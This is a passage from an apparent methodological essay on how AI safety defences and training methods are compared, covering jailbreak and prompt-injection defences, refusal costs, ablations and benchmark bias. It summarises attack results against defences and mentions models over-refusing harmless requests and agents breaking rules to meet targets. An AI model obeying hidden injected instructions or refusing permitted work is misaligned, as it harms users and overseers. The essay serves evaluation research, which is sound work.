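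Changing how researchers run an attack can also reverse a ranking. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for a fixed science-fiction scenario. When they allowed both attacks five answers per request, which also reduced the rewriting attack from five searches to one, its success rate was 16% and the scenario's was 66%. Beyer and colleagues accept that small datasets can still be useful when the effect is large. A test with 50 requests would clearly show a fall from 90% to 10%, but not a 5-point lead.

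### Defences that faced only weak attacks

Testing a defence against a weak attack can make it look better than it is, just as comparing a method with a weak baseline can. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. They deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of compute, so the results show that these defences can fail but not how much harder they make an attack.

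Two later studies adapted attacks to defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that adapting the attack raised its success rate most where the fixed attack had been least effective. The rate rose from 36.9% to 69.8% against one defence, but by at most 7 points against most others, because the fixed attack already worked well against them. Fixed attacks therefore exaggerated the differences between defences.

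### Equal rates of wrongly refused requests

A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks, so a defence's attack success rate means little without its rate of false refusals. Suppose a new training method blocks 95% of attacks and refuses 5% of harmless requests, while a simple filter blocks 90% and refuses 0.1%. The filter's threshold is adjustable, so the fair way to compare them is to lower it until the filter also refuses 5% of harmless requests, and then count the blocked attacks again.

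When ordinary refusal training is the baseline, it needs to be tested in the same way as the new method, on harmless questions as well as attacks. If it blocks as many attacks as the new method but refuses more harmless questions, a paper that reports only the attacks won't show the new method's advantage.

The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are used. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

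*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes with language-model classifiers by setting their thresholds on the same validation data, to a target false-alarm rate. It counts false alarms per session because a single one can interrupt harmless work. When classifiers give whole-number scores, many sessions tie, so these classifiers often can't hit the target exactly and may have to use a stricter threshold than the probes.

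### What recent safeguards cost

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) placed one filter on the user's input and another on the model's output. The filters added 23.7% to the computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then added a first stage that uses less computation and passes only suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic, to the main classifier. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and the researchers counted each attack that worked on more than five of the questions.

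| System | Successful attacks | Queries | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |

The researchers set the thresholds so that the classifiers refused or flagged about 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, which makes the comparison better matched than most. But the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally hard to break, two or fewer of the 15 successful attacks would be against the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for testers changed before the third test.

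The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage and a probe combined with a classifier as its second. Cunningham and colleagues report that it uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the original pair of filters, so the saving over those filters is about 27 times. Only part of the 40-fold saving comes from the new design. The two-stage version without probes used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but an updated second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the extra stage and other changes. Adding probes then reduced compute by a further factor of 8.

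The final system flagged 0.05% of conversations on production traffic, equivalent to two or three in 5,000, compared with about 19 for the 2025 filters. The improvement is probably real, even though the samples come from different periods. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers in the paid programme hadn't found such an attack on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

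On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probes alone were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers and added almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a similar saving and notes that monitoring every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. But its probes for cyberattack requests failed on long inputs when trained only on short ones. A comparison on short prompts at equal refusal rates would have missed this weakness.

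## Separating a training method from its data, compute and starting model

Teams that introduce a new safety training method usually change other things at the same time. They might collect new examples, have a stronger model write the answers, train for longer than earlier teams did, and start from a newer model, and any of these changes could produce the reported gain.

| What changed | How it can produce a gain | Control |
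|---|---|---|
| Examples | The new prompts are more numerous or closer to the test | Train the old method on the same prompts |
| Teacher model | A better model wrote the answers | Use the same teacher for both methods |
| Training steps | The model had more updates | Train the baseline for equally long |
| System prompt | An instruction at test time does some of the work | Test both models with and without it |
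| Starting checkpoint | The model was already safer or more capable | Start both methods from the same model and report its score |
| Decoding | A different way of choosing tokens filters out bad answers | Decode both models in the same way |

Each control isolates one factor only if the factors don't interact, as in the earlier two-by-two example. Changing the system prompt or decoding doesn't require retraining, but testing every combination of the other four changes takes 16 training runs, so most papers test only a few combinations.

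### Preference training from the same start

In preference training, DPO uses pairs of better and worse answers to train the language model directly, while PPO first uses the pairs to train a reward model. With PPO, the language model then generates new answers, and training reinforces those with high rewards.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. Better data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tests. These are the largest gains in different categories, so they can't be used to divide a single improvement between data and algorithm. But a paper that introduced a new algorithm together with better data could easily attribute most of the data's effect to the algorithm.

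Even a comparison between PPO and DPO does not isolate the effect of the training objective. PPO uses more compute and learns from answers that the model writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set. Part of PPO's advantage may therefore come from fresh data.

Dozens of papers have proposed alternatives to DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and seven of these alternatives. Most start from a model already fine-tuned on good answers, but two, ORPO and ASFT, combine that fine-tuning with preference training in a single stage. To test whether combining them helps, the researchers used the same dataset for both stages and let the one-stage versions train for up to two passes, which kept the amount of training similar. Both methods performed better when the stages were separate.

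ORPO and ASFT also lacked a setting, $\beta$, that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences between answers. The researchers added it and tuned every algorithm over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. After this, the advantages earlier papers had reported often disappeared, and all the alternatives performed about as well as DPO or worse.

One difference did remain. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the model's scores for the better and the worse answer, a pairwise loss such as DPO's depends only on the gap between them, while a pointwise loss treats each answer separately. In their simplest forms, these are

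$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(\beta s_w - \beta s_l), \qquad L_{\text{point}} = -\log \sigma(\beta s_w) - \log \sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

With $\beta = 1$, scores of 1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one give a pairwise loss of 0.13 and a pointwise loss of 0.63. Scores of 3 and 1 have the same gap, so the pairwise loss is still 0.13. The pointwise loss rises to 1.36 because the worse answer now has a positive score. If some prompts raise the scores of all their answers, training with a pointwise loss works to correct this even when the order is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to prompt-specific biases of this kind. How each algorithm computes the scores mattered much less.

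The tests covered general instructions, summaries and mathematics, so the ranking of algorithms might differ for refusals. In these tests, most algorithms needed only 5% to 10% of the first-stage data to reach at least 95% of their full-data score. A modest difference in the amount of that data would therefore have little effect on the comparison, whereas leaving the stage out for one algorithm would distort it badly.

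### Longer answers

Judges of general quality tend to prefer longer answers, so an algorithm can score higher by making a model wordier. The algorithms also treat length differently. DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while SimPO, one of the alternatives, averages them.

A common correction fits a model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then predicts what would happen if the answers were equally long. In simplified form, the probability that an answer wins is

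$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + b\,d)$$

where $q$ is the difference in quality, $d$ the difference in length and $b$ the judge's preference for length. If $q$ is 0.2 and $b\,d$ is 0.6, the answer wins 69% of the time, but setting $d$ to zero reduces this to 55%.

The correction can be large compared with the gaps between algorithms. One of Gorbatovski and colleagues' models, which had only been through the first stage, won 4.5% of comparisons before the correction and 6.7% after it, presumably because its answers were short. However, a longer answer may be better, for example if it explains a refusal and suggests a safe alternative. Setting $d$ to zero can then remove part of a real improvement, so it is useful to report both figures and the average length.

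### Most of FATE's gain came from its simplest part

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes FATE, a method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks identify its failures. The same model then uses feedback from the checks to write eight corrected versions of each failed attempt.

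The checks score these repairs on security, usefulness, needless refusal and valid tool use. FATE discards repairs that fall below minimum scores, then any repair that another one matches or beats on every measure. The model trains on a selection of the rest and goes through reinforcement learning based on the same scores. By default, the whole process runs twice.

On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, FATE reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 0.812 to 0.540. Yin and colleagues also ran simpler versions. In the table, these versions are successive steps, each shown with its share of the total reduction.

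| Version | Attack success | Share of the fall | Task success under attack | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.812 | | 0.132 | |
| Longer ordinary training | 0.781 | 11% | 0.154 | 8% |
| Unfiltered self-repairs | 0.621 | 59% | 0.281 | 49% |
| Selected repairs, no reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 18% | 0.361 | 31% |
| Full FATE | 0.540 | 12% | 0.392 | 12% |

Training on unfiltered repairs accounts for 70% of FATE's reduction in attack success, including 11% from longer training alone. The selection procedure and reinforcement learning, which most of the paper's mathematics describes, add the remaining 30%. The exact split depends on treating separate runs as successive steps in this order. FATE as a whole deserves credit for more than that 30%, because the unfiltered repairs are also part of it.

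Balancing the four measures when choosing repairs did little to stop attacks but, as intended, helped the agent finish its tasks. When Yin and colleagues chose repairs by security score alone, attack success was 0.552, almost as low as with full FATE, but task success was only 0.286.

The FATE paper's abstract reports a 33.5% reduction in attack success "compared with strong baselines", but that reduction is relative to the starting model's rate of 0.812. The strongest existing defence in the comparison, a filter that limits which tools the agent can use, reached 0.552 without any training, and FATE's rate is only 2% lower. FATE has a clearer lead on AgentHarm, where it complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, compared with 28.1% for the best existing method.

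One figure behind the split, the unfiltered version's score, is doubtful. All four of that version's scores, two on each benchmark, also appear in another table for a version of FATE with a quarter of the usual number of checks. Two different experiments are unlikely to match to three decimal places on all four. Using the attack success rate from picking one repair at random instead, 0.642, would still put the share attributed to unselected repairs, including longer training, at 63%.

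### A lead that survived the same prompts

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, can lose some of their safety training when developers train them further on mathematics and code. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) restore it with answers that the model writes itself. Before each harmful prompt, they add an instruction that identifies the prompt as harmful and tells the model to refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. A second model removes any unsafe answers, and the original model trains on the rest without the instruction. It also trains on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

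One of the baselines, SafePath, only trains the model to begin its reasoning with a fixed sentence about thinking of safety first. The original SafePath recipe uses 400 examples, while ThinkSafe draws its prompts from a collection of 40,000. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained SafePath on ThinkSafe's prompts. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B in percent. The second column averages three tests with harmful requests, and the last column averages those three and a test for false refusals.

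| Model | Harmful answers | False refusals | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| SafePath, 400 examples | 27.1 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| SafePath, same prompts as ThinkSafe | 14.7 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The paper reports harm rates of 4.5% and 11.5%, but these are averages that include false refusals. The rates of harmful answers alone are 5.6% and 14.7%. With its original data, SafePath trailed by 21.5 points on this measure. Using the same prompts reduced the gap to 9.1 points, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from the prompts. The remaining gain is still large, and it didn't come with worse performance on harmless requests.

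This control doesn't show which part of ThinkSafe produced the remaining gain, because SafePath trains on one sentence and ThinkSafe on complete answers. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the model writes its own training data. They tested the effect of this by having similarly sized models from two families write refusals for each other, with the same instruction. Training on Qwen3-1.7B's answers improved the safety average of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 for training on its own answers. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also gained more from another model's answers than from its own, 25.3 points compared with 14.3.

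In both cases, however, training on the other model's answers made the student worse at reasoning. Training the student on its own answers therefore seems to protect its reasoning, and the safety gain comes mainly from training on reasoned refusals, whichever model writes them.

Another control removed the instruction to refuse, and Qwen3-8B then had a four-test average of 21.3%, slightly worse than the starting model. But this version sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If the model answers a prompt safely half the time, the prompt has a 3% chance of staying in the data. The control therefore removed most of the prompts the model could have learned from, as well as the instruction. Keeping any prompt with at least one safe answer would have been a fairer test.

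All the methods compared with ThinkSafe here train the model. Adding a baseline without any training, in which a system prompt asks the starting model to check for harmful requests, would show how much of the gain requires training.

### When one model starts lower

Further training on harmless data can undo safety training. To compare how well two models withstand this, researchers must account for where each model started.

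Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text in which they had rewritten harmful passages as educational ones. They also added dialogues with refusals, texts about ethics, and a special tag inside passages that remained harmful. They then gave a model trained on this data and a conventionally pretrained one the same kind of safety training, and afterwards trained both on school mathematics. SafeBeam is a decoding method that, at each step, drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the harmfulness tag as the next token. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

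| Model | After pretraining | After safety training | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

Maini and colleagues describe the safety-pretrained models as highly robust, with "only a marginal increase" after the mathematics training. Critics objected that the rates mostly returned to where they had been before safety training, and that the safety-pretrained model simply had less far to return. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the rates in the three columns, the share of the safety training's effect that was lost is

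$$u = \frac{a_3 - a_2}{a_1 - a_2}$$

The share lost is 88% for standard pretraining, 79% for safety pretraining and 72% with SafeBeam. If the safety-pretrained model had also lost 88%, its final rate would have been 25.3%. About 13.5 points of its final 15.8-point advantage over the standard model therefore come from its lower starting level, and 2.3 from better retention.

The critics are right about the robustness claim, but defenders of the paper point out that safety pretraining had the lowest rates at every stage, which benefits users of the final model whatever the reason. The evidence supports safety pretraining more as a way to make a model less harmful to begin with than as a way to make later safety training last.

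The headline result, a fall from 38.8% to about 8%, also combines the effects of the new pretraining and SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model's rate is 23.0%, so the pretraining accounts for 52% of the fall and SafeBeam for the other 48%. SafeBeam needs a model trained with the tag, so it can't be added to the standard model as is. Maini and colleagues came close to testing that combination by introducing the tag during fine-tuning instead, which gave a rate of about 30%. They conclude that the tag has to be introduced early, but the model in this test apparently also lacked the rewritten text and refusals. If so, the timing of the tag was not the only difference.

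They also added the new kinds of data one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training. Using only the safest web text raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten passages then lowered it to 33.6%, followed by refusal dialogues to 25.1% and texts on ethics to 20.0%. The paper credits the ethics texts with the largest gain, but they lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues. Adding the data in a different order might have changed how much each kind appeared to contribute. Developers usually put refusal dialogues in the later safety training, so another useful control would move all the new dialogues there.

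*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to ordinary pretraining data and reports that this complements later safety training, with only a marginal effect on general abilities. Fine-tuning a finished model on the same documents would show whether they have to be added during pretraining.

The measured gain from a method that repairs damaged models depends on whether the baseline is the damaged model or the original. In *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning five models on ordinary tasks raised their average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%. A reusable add-on, extracted by comparing a safe model with a deliberately weakened copy, then lowered it to 28.4%. That final rate is 11.5 points below the fine-tuned models' rate but only 3.8 points below the originals'.

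Both figures are legitimate, since a developer who has already fine-tuned a model needs the repair. The comparison with rival methods also used data carefully, giving the same 3,000 safety examples to each method that needed them. But it left out plain fine-tuning on those examples, which would have shown whether the add-on works better than training directly on the data used to make it.

### Safety scores that follow capability

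Even with the same data and starting model, a method can raise a safety score by making the model more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how often safety benchmark scores rise with general capability. They combined dozens of models' results on standard tests into one capability score, the main direction along which the results vary, and measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

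Many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated strongly with capability and training compute. Others showed little correlation or a negative one. More capable models did worse on tests of hazardous knowledge, for example, because they had more of it. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and recommended benchmarks whose scores can be separated from capability.

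Later results suggest that the relation still depends heavily on the test. The next table gives percentages for Qwen3 starting models before ThinkSafe or FATE is applied. The AgentDojo attack rates come from Yin and colleagues, and the other figures come from Lee and colleagues.

| Parameters | Reasoning score | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Attack success, AgentDojo |
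|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.0 | 66.5 | 52.8 | 88.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 64.9 | 36.1 | 51.1 | 86.2 |
| 4 billion | 74.5 | 8.3 | 43.0 | 83.8 |
| 8 billion | 76.1 | 4.5 | 38.4 | 81.2 |
| 14 billion | 82.6 | 3.2 | 35.1 | 91.6 |
| 32 billion | 82.7 | 5.1 | 36.5 | 68.4 |

On StrongREJECT's requests, the share of harmful answers fell by 58 percentage points between the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the one with 4 billion, without any new safety method. A paper that compared its own 4-billion-parameter model with another paper's 0.6-billion-parameter model could therefore report a large gain for a method that does nothing. The rate fell much less on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests, and on AgentDojo the rate was highest for the second-largest model. Six models from one family are too few for firm conclusions, and the developer's own safety training may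 have differed between sizes.

If a larger model gives fewer false answers, its users benefit whether or not the improvement came from safety research. That is a good reason to choose the larger model, at least for uses where its greater abilities add no new danger. It is a weaker reason to adopt the method or fund more work on it, because the next generation of models might bring the same improvement anyway. Greater capability also makes a model more useful for harm when its safeguards fail, and scores for truthfulness or refusals don't measure this.

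A correlation across models also doesn't show how a particular method works. A method can improve a benchmark that usually correlates with capability without making the model more capable. Reporting capability before and after training is a simple way to check for this. ThinkSafe passes this check. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it lowered the average of the four safety tests from 17.4% to 3.0%, while the reasoning score fell from 82.6% to 82.1%.

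## Papers that introduce a benchmark and a method together

Some papers introduce both a safety method and the benchmark used to evaluate it. WMDP introduced RMU, for example, and AxBench introduced ReFT-r1. A team in this position chooses the tasks, the metric and what an attacker can do. It runs the competing methods itself, so it decides how carefully to tune them. It also decides when to stop revising its own method, often after seeing the benchmark scores.

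These choices can favour the new method even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose two methods are equally good, there are three reasonable ways to design the test, and each design independently has a 50% chance of favouring the new method. The new method will then win on at least one design 88% of the time. A researcher whose method loses on the first design may look for a flaw in that design, find a real one and switch to the second, but would not have looked if the method had won. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar asymmetry, in which researchers tend to look for bugs when their own method does badly but accept a bad result from a competitor's. Researchers also fit the method to the test by keeping the revisions that raise its score.

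### New methods in other people's tests

Researchers who study biological data have tried to measure this bias. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had tested their own methods, and none presented its method as good but not the best. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them. A post on the blog Simply Statistics (2011) describes a genomics conference where every speaker's results ranked the speaker's own method first and an existing program, Bowtie, second, so the writer could conclude only that Bowtie was best.

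Such counts don't prove bias, because new methods should be better than old ones and researchers may not publish those that aren't. Buchka and colleagues therefore compared results for the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods all clean up raw data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each pair, the researchers recorded which method did better in the paper that introduced the newer one, and which did better in later papers by people who had developed neither. The table shows how often the newer method won, counting each tie as half a win.

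| Unit of comparison | Introducing papers | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate tests within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

If the newer methods were no better than the older ones, they would win about 50% of the time. They do seem to be better on average, but about two thirds of their lead above 50% disappeared in the later papers. The study counts wins but doesn't measure their size, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were which. Some of the fall would occur even without biased testing, because if journals mainly accept methods that win, some of the published winners were just lucky.

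In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two papers that proposed methods for grouping cancer patients and two that proposed methods for finding genes whose activity differs between conditions. They tested each method using the data, competing methods and metrics from the other paper on the same task.

| Method | In its own paper's test | In the other paper's test |
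|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly first of 4 | Among the worst 3 of 8 at finding groups that differ in survival |
| NEMO | First or joint first on 2 of 4 measures | First of 4 |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good, apart from some clear failures | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

The data made the most difference. Both cancer papers used the same public source, and all ten cancer types in NEMO's test also appeared in PINSPlus's. PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of those ten in its own paper's version of the data, so Nießl and colleagues mainly blame how each team prepared the data. NEMO was the only method that still performed well when retested. NEMO's team had taken its test from a comparison study it had published earlier, so it had less freedom to fit the test to the method.

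Four methods are too few for a general estimate, and there are innocent explanations, such as outsiders choosing worse settings than a method's inventors would or using the method on data it was not meant for. Mistakes don't always favour the authors either, since a scoring error in the SFMEB paper made some competitors look better than they were.

The same kind of bias probably affects AI safety, but the percentages may be quite different. The cancer papers at least started from existing data, whereas researchers who build a safety benchmark often write the tasks themselves. Defences also face attackers who adapt to them, so their scores can fall much further than those of a method for analysing fixed data.

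### HarmBench and its defence

*HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), tests jailbreaks and models' resistance to them. Earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups, and the maximum length of the target model's answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed this length and provided 510 harmful behaviours and a judge. Its rules forbid tuning on the 410 behaviours in the test set. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models.

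They also introduced a defence called R2D2, which trains a model against attacks generated during training. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, it takes eight of them and strengthens them against the current model with GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients. It then updates the model to reduce

$$L = -\log\left(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\right) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + L_{\text{chat}}$$

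Here $x$ is the attack prompt, $t$ is the harmful text the attack is designed to elicit, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The last term is ordinary training on conversations, meant to keep the model useful.

R2D2 was trained against the GCG attack, which succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 chat models. Averaged over all attacks, R2D2 came third, behind both Llama 2 models. Mazeika and colleagues reported both results and noted that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. HarmBench's separate test set can reveal whether a defence has only learned to refuse particular requests, but it can't by itself reveal whether the defence has specialised in a particular attack.

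The evidence that R2D2 remained useful was weaker. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. But the paper names Zephyr 7B as the natural comparison for R2D2. HarmBench contains only harmful behaviours, so it could not measure whether R2D2 also refused harmless requests.

Later tests supplied much of the missing evidence. Two months after the release, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reported a 100% success rate against R2D2 with an attack adapted to it. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, May 2024) tested R2D2 on 40 of HarmBench's behaviours. GCG never succeeded, but PAIR succeeded 60% of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful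 ones, such as "Tell me a story". R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 58%, but a model that answered even 58% of such requests would be a poor assistant.

According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 overfitted to the grammar of the harmful requests. They add that earlier evaluations used the chat template (the markers that show whose turn it is) in safety tests but left it out of usefulness tests. A model that refuses too much only when the template is present would pass both. MT-Bench uses the template, but its questions presumably look less like HarmBench's requests.

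Xhonneux and colleagues were not neutral, since they were proposing a rival defence and had written the harmless test themselves. Their method alters the numbers that represent each token instead of searching for attack text, and its training uses 299 times less computation than R2D2's. Mazeika and colleagues had called R2D2 "highly efficient" relative to a very slow baseline, since GCG normally took 20 minutes to produce a single attack prompt. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which proposes another rival, also reports that R2D2 needs much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. It found that refusal training without attacks often failed to make models more robust, which supports R2D2's basic idea of training against attacks.

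R2D2 therefore proved resistant to GCG but less useful than first reported. HarmBench has held up better. Xhonneux and colleagues used its training data and its judge, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes it as a standardised benchmark. The review counts the link with R2D2 as a strength because researchers can develop attacks and defences together under controlled conditions.

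### Joint releases from 2025

AxBench, by contrast, reported that its own method, ReFT-r1, lost clearly to prompting, so the researchers probably didn't design the test to favor their method. But they had trained one of their baselines, the plain steering vector, badly.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes other joint releases from 2025. SafeToolBench, which tests whether a system can recognise unsafe plans before an agent carries them out, came with a method that caught 83% of the unsafe plans, 15 to 30 percentage points more than the baselines. GuardAgent, a system that checks agents' actions, came with two tests and was more than 98% accurate on the one about access to healthcare data. Both methods were scored on the tests released with them, and such scores tend to fall later. The 83% figure is also hard to interpret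 without a false-alarm rate.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

The choice of benchmark also determines which risks a method is tested against. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known types of risk and 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A defence can therefore score well on most of these benchmarks by handling a predefined list of dangers, and preventing a serious harm often raises its score no more than preventing a trivial one.

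Li and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks for agents in May 2026. Of these, 24 measured only safety and one measured needless refusals, so a method that made agents refuse more could look like an improvement on most of them. They also tested twelve models on four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which some of the models behaved unsafely. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target.

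| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of the twelve models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the lowest on AgentDojo. To measure how well the four rankings agreed, Li and colleagues used Kendall's $W$:

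$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks on $m$ benchmarks, $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums, and $n$ is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, and four unrelated rankings give 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues report 0.10, and the rounded rates in their table give about 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. Both values are below 0.25, so neither is a sign of agreement.

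The benchmarks mostly measure different risks, so low agreement between them doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. For example, a model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still follow instructions hidden in a web page. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and ten of the twelve models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranks them.

The AgentDojo column also looks odd, because it shows three of the most capable models obeying every hidden instruction, while in InjecAgent they obeyed none. Li and colleagues consider the 100% rates genuine because the models' rankings were similar across AgentDojo's settings, but the rankings would be just as similar if the scale were reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the rates as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which is correct only if a high score means that the attack failed. If it means that the attack succeeded, the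 column has to be reversed. $W$ then rises to about 0.56, and the columns' rankings agree more than chance would easily explain.

The main finding therefore depends on a detail that should be checked, though some reversals don't involve AgentDojo. For example, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate on InjecAgent and the second lowest on ODCV-Bench. The study ranks models, not safety methods, but a method's lead could also depend on which risk is tested.

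### When no benchmark exists yet

Researchers working on a new problem may reply that no benchmark exists for it. This is often true, and the people who understand the problem best may be the only ones able to build one. That is a good reason to publish the benchmark, but it doesn't make the method's score on it impartial. Usually part of the claim can also be tested with existing material. For example, harmless questions like those in XSTest could have shown whether R2D2 refused too much.

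The best evidence is a later comparison by people with no stake in the result. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* gives three criteria for such a study. The study's main purpose must be to compare methods rather than introduce a new one, its authors must generally not have developed the methods they compare, and its data and metrics must be sensible. Xhonneux and colleagues' test of R2D2 fails the first criterion and only partly meets the second, since they had a competing method.

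Researchers who release a benchmark and a method together can provide some of this evidence themselves. They can fix the tasks, metric and baselines before developing the method, and report any later changes. They can also hold out test cases that match the scope of their claim. To show that a defence resists jailbreaks in general, they need to test it on kinds of attack not used in training, as well as on new harmful requests. Running the method on another team's benchmark also helps, even if the fit is imperfect, provided that they explain the mismatch.

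Nießl and colleagues suggest asking the inventors of competing methods to run the baselines or check their settings. Another option is an open challenge in which the organisers fix the test and other teams submit their methods, as in the DREAM challenges in biology. Outsiders also need the code for the whole comparison, including the baselines. Nießl and colleagues struggled to find even four papers for their experiment, mostly because authors had published code for using their method but not for reproducing their results.

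## AI agents as authors of methods and builders of baselines

AI agents can now propose a training method, write the code, run the experiment and revise the method based on its score, and they can repeat this hundreds of times. By the earlier calculation for tuning, the best of 150 equally good variants scores about 2.6 standard deviations above their average, so a method that an agent picked from 150 attempts should be compared with a baseline that also had many attempts. Agents can also build and tune the baselines that people skip for lack of time.

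### Baselines built by an agent

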